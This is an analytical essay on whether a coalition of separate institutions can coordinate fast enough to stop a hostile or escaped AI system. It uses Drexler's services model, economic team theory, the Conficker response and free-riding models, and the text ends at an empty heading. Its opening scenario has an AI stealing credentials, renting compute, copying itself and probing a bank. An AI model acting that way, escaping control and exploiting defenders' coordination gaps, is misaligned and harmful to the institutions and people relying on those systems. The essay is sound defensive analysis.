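# The cost of coordination in defensive coalitions facing a single AI attacker

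## The question and the argument behind it

A defensive coalition is a set of separate firms, agencies or states that defend against a common threat while each keeps its own authority. If an AI system turned hostile or escaped its developer's control, such a coalition would probably have to respond, because no single body owns all the networks, data centres and banks the system could use. The members would have to share information, agree on what was happening and act together. The attacker, whether one system or many copies of it with a single aim, would have no partners to persuade. Writers on AI safety disagree about how much that difference matters. It might be a nuisance to the defenders, or it might give the attacker a lead they could never make up.

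Suppose an AI system steals a password from a small software supplier and uses it to enter the cloud account of a hospital group that buys the supplier's software. There it rents a large amount of computing and runs more copies of itself, which begin to probe a bank. Engineers at the supplier see one login from an unfamiliar address. Staff at the cloud company see a paying customer ordering more machines than usual. The hospital notices a slow records server, and the bank's security team sees slightly more scanning than it gets every day. Each observation has an innocent explanation, and on its own evidence each team would be right to wait until morning to investigate. Only someone who saw all four would recognise an intrusion. For that to happen, somebody at the hospital has to suspect the supplier, find the right person there and persuade a lawyer to allow the logs to be shared. The cloud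 company then has to decide whether to cut off a hospital on a third party's word. The attacker already knows how the four events are connected because it caused them all. This case is invented, but AI agents did break into a real company, the model-hosting firm Hugging Face, in July 2026.

### Services, and who decides

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a developed defence of the idea that people and institutions should hold the decisions in a world of very capable AI. Drexler argued against picturing advanced AI as a single mind with aims of its own. A later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, summarizes his view as "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity." On his account, AI development already produces services, meaning systems that perform a particular task in limited time and with limited resources.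 His stock example is a translation system, which finishes its job once it has translated a text. It could draw on more knowledge of chemistry and history than any person has and still have no plans for the world. Drexler expected services to widen until they covered nearly every task, including developing new services, and he called the result comprehensive AI services. This scheme still includes agents, in the sense of systems that plan and act toward goals, as products with limited jobs. He saw no need for one general agent that holds the goals, makes the plans and carries them out.

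Drexler divided decisions between machines and people according to how much speed matters. A missile-defence system or a trading program has to respond faster than a person can, and he expected competition to push such tactical decisions to machines. He thought strategy was different, because the stakes are higher, quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer people excellent options. He also thought human choice need not slow the response, because leaders can approve a prompt response before the event that calls for it. American strategists, for example, have planned and revised nuclear policy over decades, yet the policy provides for an overwhelming strike at very short notice. Leaders in a hurry could also pick by instinct from a menu of good options. He thought shocks that demand a large strategic rethink at superhuman speed would probably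 be rare.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018), a London talk that preceded the report, had already treated warfare as the hard case. AI would run the tactics, and commanders would choose among plans by weighing the effect on enemy forces against civilian deaths and international opinion. They would have time to choose, "since strategy unfolds relatively slowly".

The same division applies to defence against a rogue AI. In the services model, a world with services this capable could also build dangerous agents. Drexler answered that security services could contain them, with far larger resources for intelligence-gathering, planning and response, while people made the strategic choices, "deliberated at a human pace". On this picture, institutional decision-making is part of the defence, because firms and governments decide, before and during a contest, what their defensive systems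 may do.

The model does not require many institutions, since Drexler considered it compatible with a handful of dominant developers as well as with a scattered field. The coalition arises because authority over networks and territory is currently divided among many parties. In *The Open Agency Model*, a post of February 2023, Drexler wrote that the systems that make catastrophic goals unachievable need not include a world-dominating AI, but that the task "may require a degree of human coordination that is difficult to achieve". His December 2024 essay *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* ties defensive stability to the "coordinated deployment of defensive systems at scale", so a coalition whose members cannot coordinate loses part of its defence.

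### The objection about speed

The 2023 post contrasts two ways of organizing a capable AI. A unitary agent has its own goals, forms plans internally, where people may be unable to read them, and carries them out itself. Drexler's alternative, the open agency, divides these functions among people and separate AI systems. People supply the goals, several models propose plans, other models criticise the proposals and help people choose, and separate systems carry out small steps under independent monitoring. Drexler granted that a unitary agent suits jobs like driving, which one person with a fast decision cycle can do alone, while an open agency fits jobs like building a factory or developing a drug.

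In defence against an AI attacker, blocking a stolen password is like driving, while shutting down a data centre that hospitals in three countries depend on is more like the factory, but under time pressure.

A commenter under the post wrote that safe AI has to be able to defeat hostile AI, and that decisions in an open agency looked "a bit slow" for that, given the number of people in Drexler's diagram. Another reader replied that models could do the evaluating, so the process would run in real time. The commenter, who had imagined a person answering every query, dropped the objection. But the exchange concerned the delay between a proposal and its approval inside one organization. Automated evaluation does not by itself send the hospital's logs to the bank or give the bank authority over the cloud company.

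Other commenters on Drexler's later writing have described the worry in military terms, as a contest between OODA loops (observe, orient, decide, act). They argue that a single agent completes the loop faster than an arrangement of services and overseers. One version of the argument assumes that engineers have hardened the world's computers and that both sides have AI good enough for extra intelligence to add little, so it does not depend on the attacker being cleverer. In this version, the unitary agent still has the advantage in how quickly it completes a loop and in how well its actions fit together across fronts and over time. The exception is campaigns to sway opinion, which unfold slowly enough that a delay matters little.

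Some of these commenters therefore want loyal, unitary "guardian" agents that can complete the loop as quickly as a rogue. Another participant applied the same logic to rival states and argued that each must be able to automate slightly more of its military than the other, a process whose limit is full automation. The question matters because, if the objection is right, defenders have a reason to give up the human choice that Drexler's model preserves.

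### Fast, coherent and strong

Arguments about AI attackers often fail to distinguish between speed, coherence and strength, but an attacker can have any one of these without the others.

Speed depends on the decision cycle, the sequence from noticing an event to acting on it. A coalition's cycle has six steps: detect, recognise, share, decide, authorise, act. In the hospital case, the supplier detects the odd login within a second, and almost all the delay comes in the later steps. The important measure is the ratio between the two sides' cycle times. If an attacker needs ten minutes for each round and a coalition needs six hours, the attacker completes 36 rounds to the coalition's one. By the time the hospital blocks the stolen password, the attacker may have been using a different one for hours, even though blocking it might have been a good response six hours earlier.

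Coherence is the degree to which separate actions serve one plan and do not undo each other. It does not depend on speed. An attacker that takes one careful step a month under a single plan is still coherent. Defenders can act quickly without coherence, as when the cloud company might wipe the rented machines within minutes and destroy the evidence that the bank needed to find its own intruder.

Strength here means the computing, money, skilled people, legal powers and physical force that a side could use if it had time. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "superpower" for an ability, such as hacking or strategic planning, in which one agent substantially exceeds the rest of civilization combined. By that definition, at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. Drexler distinguished superpowers from "supercapabilities", which only have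 to be enormous by present standards. An AI might hack far better than any living person and still have no superpower, because the defenders have systems just as good. He also expected any single AI system to exist among others whose combined abilities exceed its own. The coalition may therefore start out much stronger than the attacker.

The argument from coordination can grant all of that. Bostrom's comparison sets the attacker against everyone else's *combined* abilities, and combining them takes time. A decisive advantage, as the term applies to this dispute, is a lead large enough to settle the outcome before the coalition can use its combined resources. Let $T_a$ be the time the attacker needs to reach the point of no return, after which the defenders can no longer reverse its gains, and let $T_c$ be the time the coalition needs to bring enough of its strength to bear to stop it. The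 attacker has a decisive advantage if

$$T_a < T_c.$$

Greater strength can shorten either time, but it does not settle which is shorter. A weaker attacker could therefore win, at least in principle.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the case for the attacker runs as follows.

1. Separate institutions that defend together pay coordination costs: the time, lost information and ill-fitting decisions that arise because several parties must act together.
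2. A unified AI attacker pays far less.
3. The difference makes the attacker faster and more coherent than the coalition.
4. That lead in speed and coherence is decisive.

The conclusion depends on all of them. If the argument failed, an attacker could still win by being stronger, but that would be a different danger, and faster coordination might do little against it.

The question is whether coordination costs are large at the pace of an attack, since nobody is likely to deny that they exist. They might be small for either of two reasons. The members might have little need of one another. If the supplier, the hospital and the bank could each repel its own part of the intrusion using only what its own staff can see, dividing the defence would do almost no harm. Or the members might already have shared alarms and standing agreements good enough to make passing on a warning nearly automatic.

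The claim about the attacker concerns a unified adversary, meaning one whose parts share one aim and act on one plan. This category is wider than Drexler's unitary agent because it includes thousands of copies that run separately. Copies with a common aim don't have to bargain over goals, but they still have to share what they find, divide the work and avoid interfering with each other, possibly over channels that the defenders are watching. The attacker's supposed advantage disappears if this coordination is nearly as hard for the copies as it is for the coalition, or if the copies don't share an aim after all, for instance because they began from different instructions. The relevant evidence therefore has to come from groups of AI agents that actually work together, rather than from an idealized single mind.

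A coalition with much higher coordination costs than its attacker need not be slower, because its members can coordinate in advance. A coalition that spends three years negotiating who may disconnect whom could then act within seconds of an attack. Responses that leaders approve in advance, which Drexler mentions, are an example. The inference from cost to speed also fails if something other than coordination causes most of the delay. If the defenders lose most of their time because nobody notices the intrusion, a lone defender would be just as slow. Similarly, an attacker that has to wait for a long computation to finish, or for a person to open a message, gains little from not having to hold meetings. The attacker might also be ahead on speed but behind on coherence, or the reverse.

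Whether a lead is decisive depends on how long the contest lasts and whether the attacker can keep its gains. A six-hour head start settles a contest that ends in six hours, but it may matter little over several months, because the defenders have time to restore machines from backups, cancel stolen credentials and bring in larger, slower resources. The premise is false if the attacker's early gains stay reversible for longer than the coalition takes to act. Drexler in effect has to reject the premise, since he holds that rogue superintelligent agents need not threaten world stability if the world prepares. Anyone who defends it has to name an early gain that nobody could undo and say how soon an attacker could secure it.

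## Coordination cost and how it grows with the number of parties

Coordination cost can be measured as the gap between what a coalition's members achieve and what they could achieve under an ideal manager. This manager would learn everything the members know as soon as they learned it, and they would all carry out the manager's orders immediately. No company meets this standard, and no group of AI copies would either, so the coalition and the AI attacker differ only in how far they fall short of it.

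Besides delay, the gap includes lost information and conflicting decisions. In the hospital case, information is lost if the supplier reports the odd login but leaves out the address it came from, which the bank would have recognised. Decisions conflict if the hospital restores its records server from a backup while the stolen password still works, which lets the intruder back in. A coalition can reduce one of these three problems by accepting more of another. Waiting for full reports adds delay, while having every member act immediately saves time but leads to more conflicting decisions.

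### Contracts, conflicts and teams

Economists usually separate coordination from the cost of making and enforcing agreements. Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that firms exist partly because buying every task on the market means finding a partner, negotiating and drawing up a contract each time. Oliver Williamson later focused on what happens after the signing, when a partner can demand better terms from a party that has invested heavily in the relationship. The eight months a hospital and a cloud company might spend negotiating who pays for an unnecessary shutdown are a contracting cost. Once they have signed, they still face the coordination cost of noticing an intrusion, telling each other about it and switching off the right machines in the right order.

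Conflict of interest is a separate problem from coordination cost. A bank might hide a break-in to protect its share price, and a company might leave the work to others. From outside, the resulting delay looks the same as a delay caused by coordination, but faster messaging would not shorten it.

Coordination has a cost even when the parties' interests don't conflict. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner showed this in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), which defines a team as a group whose members want the same outcome but know different things. Each member follows a rule that turns what they know into an action. Marschak and Radner look for the rules, and the messages between members, that give the team the best average result after subtracting the cost of the messages.

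Suppose two firms share a data link, and each has an alarm that rings half the time, independently of the other. There is an intruder on the link only when both alarms ring, and cutting the link then saves 10 units of damage. Cutting it at any other time costs 4 units in lost business. One firm controls the switch. If it knows only that its own alarm has rung, the chance of an intruder is one half, so cutting the link gains 3 units on average (half of 10 minus half of 4). The firm should therefore cut whenever its alarm rings, which earns 1.5 units per period on average. If it asks the other firm first, it cuts only when both alarms ring, a quarter of the time, and earns 2.5 units. Asking is worth 1 unit per period, so if waiting for the answer costs more than that on average, the firm should cut without asking and accept that half its cuts will be mistakes. Even though the two firms agree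 about everything, they lose something to either delay or mistaken cuts.

Grüner (2007), in *Protocol Design and (De-)Centralization*, studied cases where aims may differ as well. In his model, an action succeeds only if two parties both take part, neither is certain which outcome it prefers, and every message takes time. Well-informed parties with similar aims did best by acting immediately, without messages or a contract. Talking helped when their aims were similar and their information was middling, since parties who knew almost nothing had nothing to pass on. A binding arrangement that used both sides' information took longest, because a third party had to collect the messages and send out instructions. It was worthwhile only if the information was good, the delay did little harm and the parties' preferences did not match too closely. The four organizations in the hospital case each held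 a weak clue, so they were in the middle range where talking helps.

If dividing the work costs this much, someone has to explain why anyone does it. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy gave the standard answer in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992). Workers who specialize become better at their narrower jobs, but somebody has to fit more pieces together. Let $B(n)$ be output per worker in a team of $n$ specialists and $C(n)$ the coordination cost per worker. Both rise with $n$, and the team does best where

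$$B(n) - C(n)$$

is largest, which is the point where one more specialist would add as much to the cost as to the output. A coalition with high coordination costs may therefore be well organized, because the costs pay for expertise and authority that no single member has. But Becker and Murphy's team can stop growing when it reaches the best size. A defensive coalition may have no such choice, because it needs the cooperation of whoever owns the systems under attack.

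### How long it takes to pool reports

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treated managers as processors with limited capacity and asked how quickly an organization can turn incoming information into a decision. Suppose $N$ reports arrive together and the organization needs one summary of them, such as a total or the highest alarm level. In one step a processor can add one item to its running result. With $P$ processors, where $P$ is no larger than $N$, the shortest possible delay is

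$$D = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{P} \right\rfloor + \left\lceil \log_2\!\left(P + N \bmod P\right) \right\rceil .$$

The brackets round the first term down and the second one up, and $N \bmod P$ is the number of reports left over after an equal division. The first term is the number of steps each processor takes to work through its own share. This leaves $P$ partial results and any leftover reports, which the processors then combine in pairs, halving the number at every step until one remains.

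For 64 reports the formula gives:

| Processors | Steps on own share | Steps to combine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 32 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 64 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The first few helpers save a lot of time, but the last 32 save none. With enough helpers, the delay grows slowly as reports are added. Going from 64 reports to 128 adds one step, and a thousand reports need only 11. A large coalition with a sensible reporting structure would therefore lose little time because of its size. The length of each step matters more. If a person needs 20 minutes to read a report, merge it with another and send the result on, seven steps take two hours and 20 minutes. Software that needs a second per step would finish in seven seconds.

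The minimum number of steps applies to machines as well as people. *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) explains that the pairing scheme is standard in computer science. Processors that share a memory can find the largest of $n$ numbers in $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ steps, or six steps for 64 numbers. Radner's processors need a seventh step because they have to send each other messages. Copies of an AI system combining 64 scattered findings would have to go through the same rounds. Their advantage over people would have to come from taking shorter steps, needing to combine less, or possibly taking in more at a time. A system that can read eight reports at once would get through 64 in two rounds, provided the reports are short enough for it to merge them without dropping important detail.

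While an organization pools reports, the situation they describe keeps changing. Van Zandt modeled an office that divides a resource among units whose needs change each period. With 64 units, a single central office acts on information that is 10 periods old. If eight divisional offices each handle eight units, they can divide their shares using information that is only seven periods old. The central office still decides how much each division gets, but because it must wait for the divisions' summaries, its information is now 14 periods old. In a defensive coalition organized this way, local defenders would act on newer information, while whoever assigned scarce investigators among them would act on older information. Van Zandt assumed that everyone has the same goal and that communication is free, so the advantage of local decisions in his model comes entirely from the time that computation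 takes.

A defender can also choose to collect less. Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt (2001), in *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty*, modelled an organization that estimates a changing quantity from noisy reports. If it takes new reports every period, the average squared error of its estimate is

$$L = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n} + d\,\sigma_v^2,$$

where $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the noise in one report, $n$ the number of reports, $d$ the delay and $\sigma_v^2$ the amount by which the situation changes each period. More reports shrink the first term and, because they take longer to pool, increase the second. Suppose the noise is 20 and pooling $n$ reports takes $\log_2 n$ periods. If the change per period is 1, the best number of reports is 16, with an error of 5.25. If the situation changes four times as fast, the best number drops to four, and the error is 13 even so.

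This suggests that defenders facing a fast attack should consult fewer people if their reports are interchangeable. Meagher and colleagues assumed that they are, because every report in their model is a reading of the same quantity, so any four will do. In the hospital case, each of the four clues was different. A coalition can safely cut duplicate reports, but it may not know in advance which ones are duplicates. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, found that larger organizations also gain by spreading varied risks and by sharing information and costs, and that these gains can outweigh the loss from acting on older information.

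### Links, hubs and who decides

Before one body can send a report to another, it needs a working link to that body. A link consists of a name, a phone number that someone answers at night, and perhaps a legal agreement to share data. If each of $n$ bodies deals directly with every other, they have to maintain $n(n-1)/2$ links, which is 66 for twelve bodies and 276 for 24. If one body acts as a hub and the rest deal only with it, they need $n-1$ links, which is 11 for twelve bodies and 23 for 24. Most pairs in a real coalition have no reason to talk, so the first formula gives an upper limit, but members may not find out which pairs matter until an attack has started.

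A hub saves links by sending everything through one place. If one person there reads the 11 incoming reports in turn, that takes 11 of Radner's steps, and if the hub's network fails, the members lose contact with each other. The hub can save links without making any decisions, by passing on what it receives and leaving each member in charge of its own systems, as many information-sharing centres do today.

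The hub shouldn't always decide, even when the members' actions have to fit closely together. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, gave the main argument for this. They modelled a company with two divisions, each making one decision that should suit local conditions but also be close to the other division's decision. For example, a multinational saves money by selling one design everywhere, but loses customers where the design doesn't match local tastes. The division managers know their own conditions, but they care too much about their own division's profits and can exaggerate because nobody can check their claims. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek compared having the managers report to a headquarters that makes both decisions for the good of the whole company with having them talk to each other and then make their own decisions.

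Managers tell headquarters more than they tell each other, because headquarters' aims are closer to their own than the other division's are, but this difference shrinks as coordination becomes more important. A headquarters that badly needs the two decisions to match will impose a compromise and give little weight to local conditions. The managers expect this, so they exaggerate more, and their reports become less useful. When the managers decide for themselves, a greater need to match makes each more willing to listen to the other, so they gain less by exaggerating. In the limit, managers communicate equally well under both arrangements, but those who decide for themselves can also use their first-hand knowledge. Alonso and colleagues concluded that decentralized decisions can be better even when coordination is extremely important.

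The conclusion holds only if each manager knows something about local circumstances that the others don't. It also assumes that the organization can settle in advance who has the right to decide, but can't bind that person to use the reports they receive in a particular way. The managers' interests must be sufficiently aligned, and the divisions can't differ too much in size. The result still holds if one division moves before the other or needs coordination more. Alonso and colleagues give the example of General Motors in the 1920s, where Alfred Sloan set up a committee for engineers from different divisions to exchange ideas and left the division managers' authority intact.

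A bank that expects a national agency to order a uniform shutdown has a reason to overstate the harm of going offline, and the agency, knowing this, has a reason to discount what the bank tells it. If the bank and its suppliers decide for themselves, and each would suffer if their shutdowns were badly matched, they have more reason to be candid. So an attacker with one commander does not automatically make better decisions than defenders without one. But Alonso and colleagues assume that talking takes no time and that there are only two divisions, so one conversation is enough. Both assumptions matter a great deal under attack. They do not show that twelve defenders with up to 66 conversations to hold would still do better than a hub that gives orders.

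### The Conficker worm

In early 2009 the creator of the malicious program Conficker deliberately increased the number of organizations that had to cooperate to stop it. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 of the defenders. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) provides a chronology from inside ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain name system.

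The Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008 among Windows computers that lacked a recent Microsoft patch. It joined them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that wait for instructions. Every day the infected machines generated a list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them. The worm's author could generate the same list and had to register only one name to send the machines new instructions. Researchers worked out the algorithm, so they could try to register or block all the names first.

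At first the defenders needed few partners. The first version of the worm used five domain endings, such as .com and .org, which three companies managed between them. A second version in December added three more endings, including China's .cn. Piscitello reports that Support Intelligence, a security firm, was registering 500 names a day at its own expense, while the Rendon Group gives 250. The figures agree if 250 is the number for each version, since both were active. Support Intelligence could not have kept paying for long, but a larger group could share the cost. In late 2008 another security company, FireEye, had used the same method against a botnet called Srizbi with the help of a few partners. It held the botnet off for about two weeks before the money ran out and the criminals took the machines back.

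Volunteers started a mailing list on 28 January 2009 and met ICANN staff, registry companies and law enforcement in Atlanta a week later. ICANN waived its registration fees. The group had already registered every name for the next ten days when Microsoft announced it on 12 February.

The author responded with a new version that generated 50,000 names a day, of which each infected machine would try 500. The names used 110 endings according to an analysis Piscitello quotes, while the Rendon Group gives both 110 and 116. Most of the endings were country codes, each with its own operator and national law, so the defenders now needed help in more than 100 countries. Piscitello dates this version to 20 February and the Rendon Group dates it to 4 March in its table, probably because laboratories had given the same letter to different variants. The code instructed the machines to start using the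 new list on 1 April. The Rendon Group says there were less than three weeks to organize the response, which fits a start in mid-March. SRI International, a research institute, had published its first analysis on 8 March, 24 days before the deadline.

According to the Rendon Group, the difficulty was coordinating people and dealing with different legal systems. The extra names were easier to handle, because once the analysts had the algorithm, software could produce the lists, and registries learned to automate the blocking. Direct contact between every pair of the 110 registries would have required 5,995 links, so ICANN acted as the hub and sent each country's registry its own list. ICANN's contact details were sometimes wrong or led to people without authority to act, and one registry accused ICANN of threatening it. Some registries would not block names without a court order, and because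 a new list came every day, even a one-day delay could leave names unblocked.

Besides losing time, the defenders shared information unevenly. Piscitello found that news travelled through personal acquaintances, so members heard different things at different times. Several people had recognized the threat by January, but staff from the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, joined the mailing list only in mid-March. Researchers outside the group had registered some of the names for their own studies, and members had to investigate those registrations before deciding what to do about them. The companies were also commercial rivals with conflicting interests, and they argued about who could talk to the press and who would get the credit.

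By late March at least 300 people were on the mailing list, too many to make decisions together. About a dozen formed a core group, and six subgroups divided the work: management, worm analysis, name registration, data from infected machines, cleaning, and public relations. Members had suggested such a split in February but did not carry it out until mid-March. Most interviewees thought it was necessary, although some leaders could no longer follow the whole effort. The core group worked by consensus and could not give orders. One member said, "we couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Several thought this had kept rival companies from leaving.

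The arrangement partly supports Alonso and colleagues. The analysts computed the lists once for everybody, but the registries had to check whether each listed name belonged to a real customer. One name due to come up on 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, which redirected it in time. A central order to block everything on the list would also have blocked legitimate websites. But the group did not meet all the model's conditions, because its members ranged from Microsoft to the registries of small countries.

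On 1 April the group blocked every name on the list, and the author sent no new instructions. All but one of the members interviewed thought the group had succeeded, at least with qualifications, in preventing a major attack, though they were judging their own work. The Rendon Group acknowledges that the author may not have tried very hard or may have been frightened off by the publicity. In March the defenders had failed to register two or three names (the study gives both numbers), mostly through human error, and more machines upgraded to the new version. Nearly a million upgraded in all. The new version let infected machines pass updates directly to one another, and about a week after the deadline the author used this to install spam software and fake antivirus programs. The group did deny the author control of the machines still running older versions, which were several times as numerous.

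The group failed to clean the infected computers. The Rendon Group estimated that between five and 13 million still carried the older versions a year after the worm's release, and Piscitello cites a count of about seven million for all versions in October 2009. Blocking the domain names had required roughly 110 registries to act, but cleaning the computers required action from millions of owners, many of whom used pirated copies of Windows and rarely updated them. The group had no authority over these owners and no budget for reaching them, and it contacted internet providers mostly through personal contacts. As long as the computers stayed infected, the registries had to keep blocking names every day. By the time the Rendon Group finished its study, some of the national registries had indicated that they would stop blocking the new version's names.

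## Free riding and the weakest member

Free riding means contributing less than one's share to a defence because others will supply it. A coalition whose members could share all information instantly might still defend itself too little, because each member weighs only its own losses. For example, many owners of computers infected with the Conficker worm left them uncleaned for a year or more, while much of the harm fell on other people. Free riding does most of its damage before an attack, when members decide how much to spend on staff, updates and spare machines.

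### Why small allies might spend less

In the early 1960s the large members of NATO spent a bigger share of their incomes on defence than most of the small ones. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) argued that ordinary national self-interest would produce this pattern, which some observers had attributed to American virtue or irresponsible allies. An alliance supplies a public good, meaning that it can't easily exclude a member from the benefit and that protecting one more member takes little away from the others. Once NATO was defending Germany and France, for example, defending Belgium cost almost nothing extra.

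In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, each country buys defence until one more unit is worth no more to it than it costs. Its allies' forces count as free defence, so the more they supply, the less it buys. Their example has two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which face equal costs, but Big values defence more. Suppose Big would buy ten units alone and Little would buy four. If both kept this up after forming an alliance, each would have the benefit of 14 units, more than either thinks worth paying for, so both would cut back. Little has no reason to buy any once Big supplies at least four, while Big keeps buying until the total reaches ten, so Big ends up paying for all ten units.

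The outcome is less extreme if Little spends part of what it saves on some defence of its own, but Big still carries more than its share. The total is also too small. Let $v_i$ be the value of one more unit to member $i$ and $c$ its cost. A member that contributes stops buying when $v_i = c$, although the alliance as a whole would gain from more defence until

$$v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_n = c.$$

Olson and Zeckhauser's remedy was for members to share the cost of each additional unit of defense in proportion to what each gains from it. A larger member can't easily force a smaller one to agree, because a threat to leave the smaller member undefended isn't credible if losing it would strengthen the enemy.

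"An Economic Theory of Alliances" allows one exception to the uneven burden. In an all-out war, a country may spend as much as it can regardless of what its allies spend, as Britain did between 1941 and 1944 while American forces grew. The members of a coalition might likewise stop free riding once they recognized a dangerous AI attack, but by then it would be too late to replace old software or train staff.

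Olson and Zeckhauser tested the model on 1964 figures for 14 NATO members. The rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the share of it spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The United States spent 9.0 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. Portugal, the second-smallest economy, had the second-highest share at 7.7 percent, and without it the correlation would be 0.73. Portugal was using troops against the independence movement in Angola, which Olson and Zeckhauser gave as an example of military spending that serves a member's private purposes. Such private benefits reduce free riding. They are common in computer security too, since a bank that updates its servers mostly protects itself.

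Later tests gave much less support to the prediction about size. The pattern was hard to find in NATO's figures after 1967. Alley (2021), in *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that members with a small share of their alliance's combined economy free ride. How threatened a member feels may matter more. Krüger and Neugart, in *Contributing to the global public good*, compared each NATO member bordering Russia or Ukraine with an artificial control country built to resemble it. They found that the border countries raised their military spending more than the controls did after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

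This fits the model's basic assumption that members pay according to how much they value defence, and it makes free riding hard to identify from spending alone. A country that spends 1 percent of its income on defence may not feel threatened, according to a commentary for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. A small software supplier may likewise spend little because it doubts that any AI system would attack it, even if it has no intention of relying on the hospital or the bank.

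### The sum, the minimum and the maximum

Olson and Zeckhauser added the members' contributions together. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that many kinds of protection don't add up this way, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied his distinction between total effort, weakest link and best shot to computer security. Varian illustrates the three cases with city walls. In total effort, the wall's strength depends on all the builders' work combined. In weakest link, attackers will come over the wall at its lowest point, so the least protected member determines the protection of all. In best shot, the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

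A defensive coalition does all three kinds of work. Searching a large network for copies of an intruder is mostly a total-effort task. Analysing a new attack is a best-shot task, because one good analysis serves everybody. Cancelling a stolen password is a weakest-link task if the intruder can get back in through any system that still accepts it.

In Varian's model a member chooses how much effort $x$ to make, at a cost of $c$ per unit, and gains $v$ if the system stays safe. Suppose the chance of staying safe is $1 - e^{-x}$, so that each extra unit of effort removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. A member deciding alone stops when the chance reaches $1 - c/v$. If effort costs 1 per unit, a hospital that values safety at 20 wants a chance of 0.95, while a supplier that values it at 5 wants only 0.80. Together they get:

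| Case | Each decides alone | Best for the two together |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Weakest link | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Best shot | 0.95 | 0.96 |

When protection depends on the pair's total effort, the hospital does all the work and the supplier free rides, but the pair lose little protection. When it depends on the weakest link, any effort the hospital makes beyond the supplier's is wasted, so the hospital settles for 0.80. The result could be even worse, because each has reason to do less if it expects the other to do less. Varian thought the best of these outcomes was the likely one, and showed that the pair reach it if one moves first and the other can see the first one's effort.

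In Varian's weakest-link case, members put in too little effort only because they differ in their costs or in how much they value safety. If they were identical in both, they would all put in the amount of effort that is best for the group. When costs vary, adding members makes a total-effort system more reliable, because the group is more likely to include someone who can do the work cheaply, but it makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the group is also more likely to include someone for whom protection is expensive.

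Varian also studied liability rules. When security depends on total effort, it is enough to make the member that can prevent a failure most cheaply pay for everyone's losses. In the weakest-link case, that rule can fail because every member's care is needed, and a member that expects full compensation has no reason to be careful. Varian's solution was a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only members that fall short of it pay. If the court in the example demanded the effort that gives a chance of 0.92, both members would do best to comply, and each would know what to expect from the other. These theorems assume that members calculate correctly and that the court can measure effort. After a real intrusion, it may be hard to establish which member let the attacker in, especially if the supplier is in another country.

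### Ten linked members

Varian's rule of the minimum does not account for chance. Suppose an attacker who gets into any one of ten linked members can reach them all, and each member independently has a 0.95 chance of keeping attackers out for a year. The chance that all ten stay safe is $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. If each member's chance were 0.99, the group's would be about 0.90. A group of a hundred would need about 0.999 from each member to reach the same 0.90. If nine of the ten members manage 0.99 and the last only 0.80, the group's chance is about 0.73, and it could not exceed 0.80 even if the other nine were perfect.

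In this version identical members can free ride, because any member's extra effort helps everyone a little. Suppose a breach costs each member 20 units of money, and a 2-unit upgrade would raise one member's chance of avoiding a breach from 0.95 to 0.99. If one member buys it, the group's chance rises by about two and a half percentage points. That is worth 5 units to the ten members together but only 0.5 to the buyer, so nobody buys it. Even if the other nine had upgraded, the last member would gain only 0.73 units from upgrading. Yet if all ten upgraded, each would gain 6.1 units for the 2 it spent. Talking doesn't change this calculation, but a minimum standard requiring all ten to upgrade would leave every member better off.

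Even if the upgrade costs only 0.6 units, a member won't buy it when nobody else has, because it would gain just 0.5. It will buy if the other nine have, because it would then gain 0.73. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, studied this kind of problem, starting with airlines, which can screen their own passengers' bags but also take on bags from other airlines. They showed that identical members often have two stable outcomes: either all invest in protection or none do. The more members go unprotected, the less each may gain by investing, sometimes almost nothing. With a hundred members at 0.95, the upgrade would be worth only 0.005 units to a lone buyer, because another member would almost certainly let the attacker in anyway.

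A coalition stuck at the bad outcome may be able to escape it by subsidizing only some of its members. In *Interdependent Security*, a later paper with the same main title, Heal and Kunreuther identified the smallest group whose investment would lead all the others to invest, and showed that getting this group to invest is also the cheapest way to get everyone to do so. In the example, the group has five members. Once five have upgraded, a sixth gains 0.62 units by spending 0.6, and the others have even more reason to follow. A subsidy of 0.1 units for each of the first five would therefore protect all ten.

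Segmentation, which means cutting or guarding the links so that a breach in one part can't expose the rest, also changes what members are willing to spend. If the ten split into two groups of five, each group's chance of a safe year is 0.77 at the old level of protection. Because fewer neighbours can undermine the upgrade, it is now worth 0.65 units to a member who buys it alone, so every member buys it at 0.6 without a subsidy. However, members lose whatever the links provided. The hospital can separate its payroll from its patient records fairly easily, but it can't cut itself off from the supplier whose software runs its wards.

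### When one breach is enough

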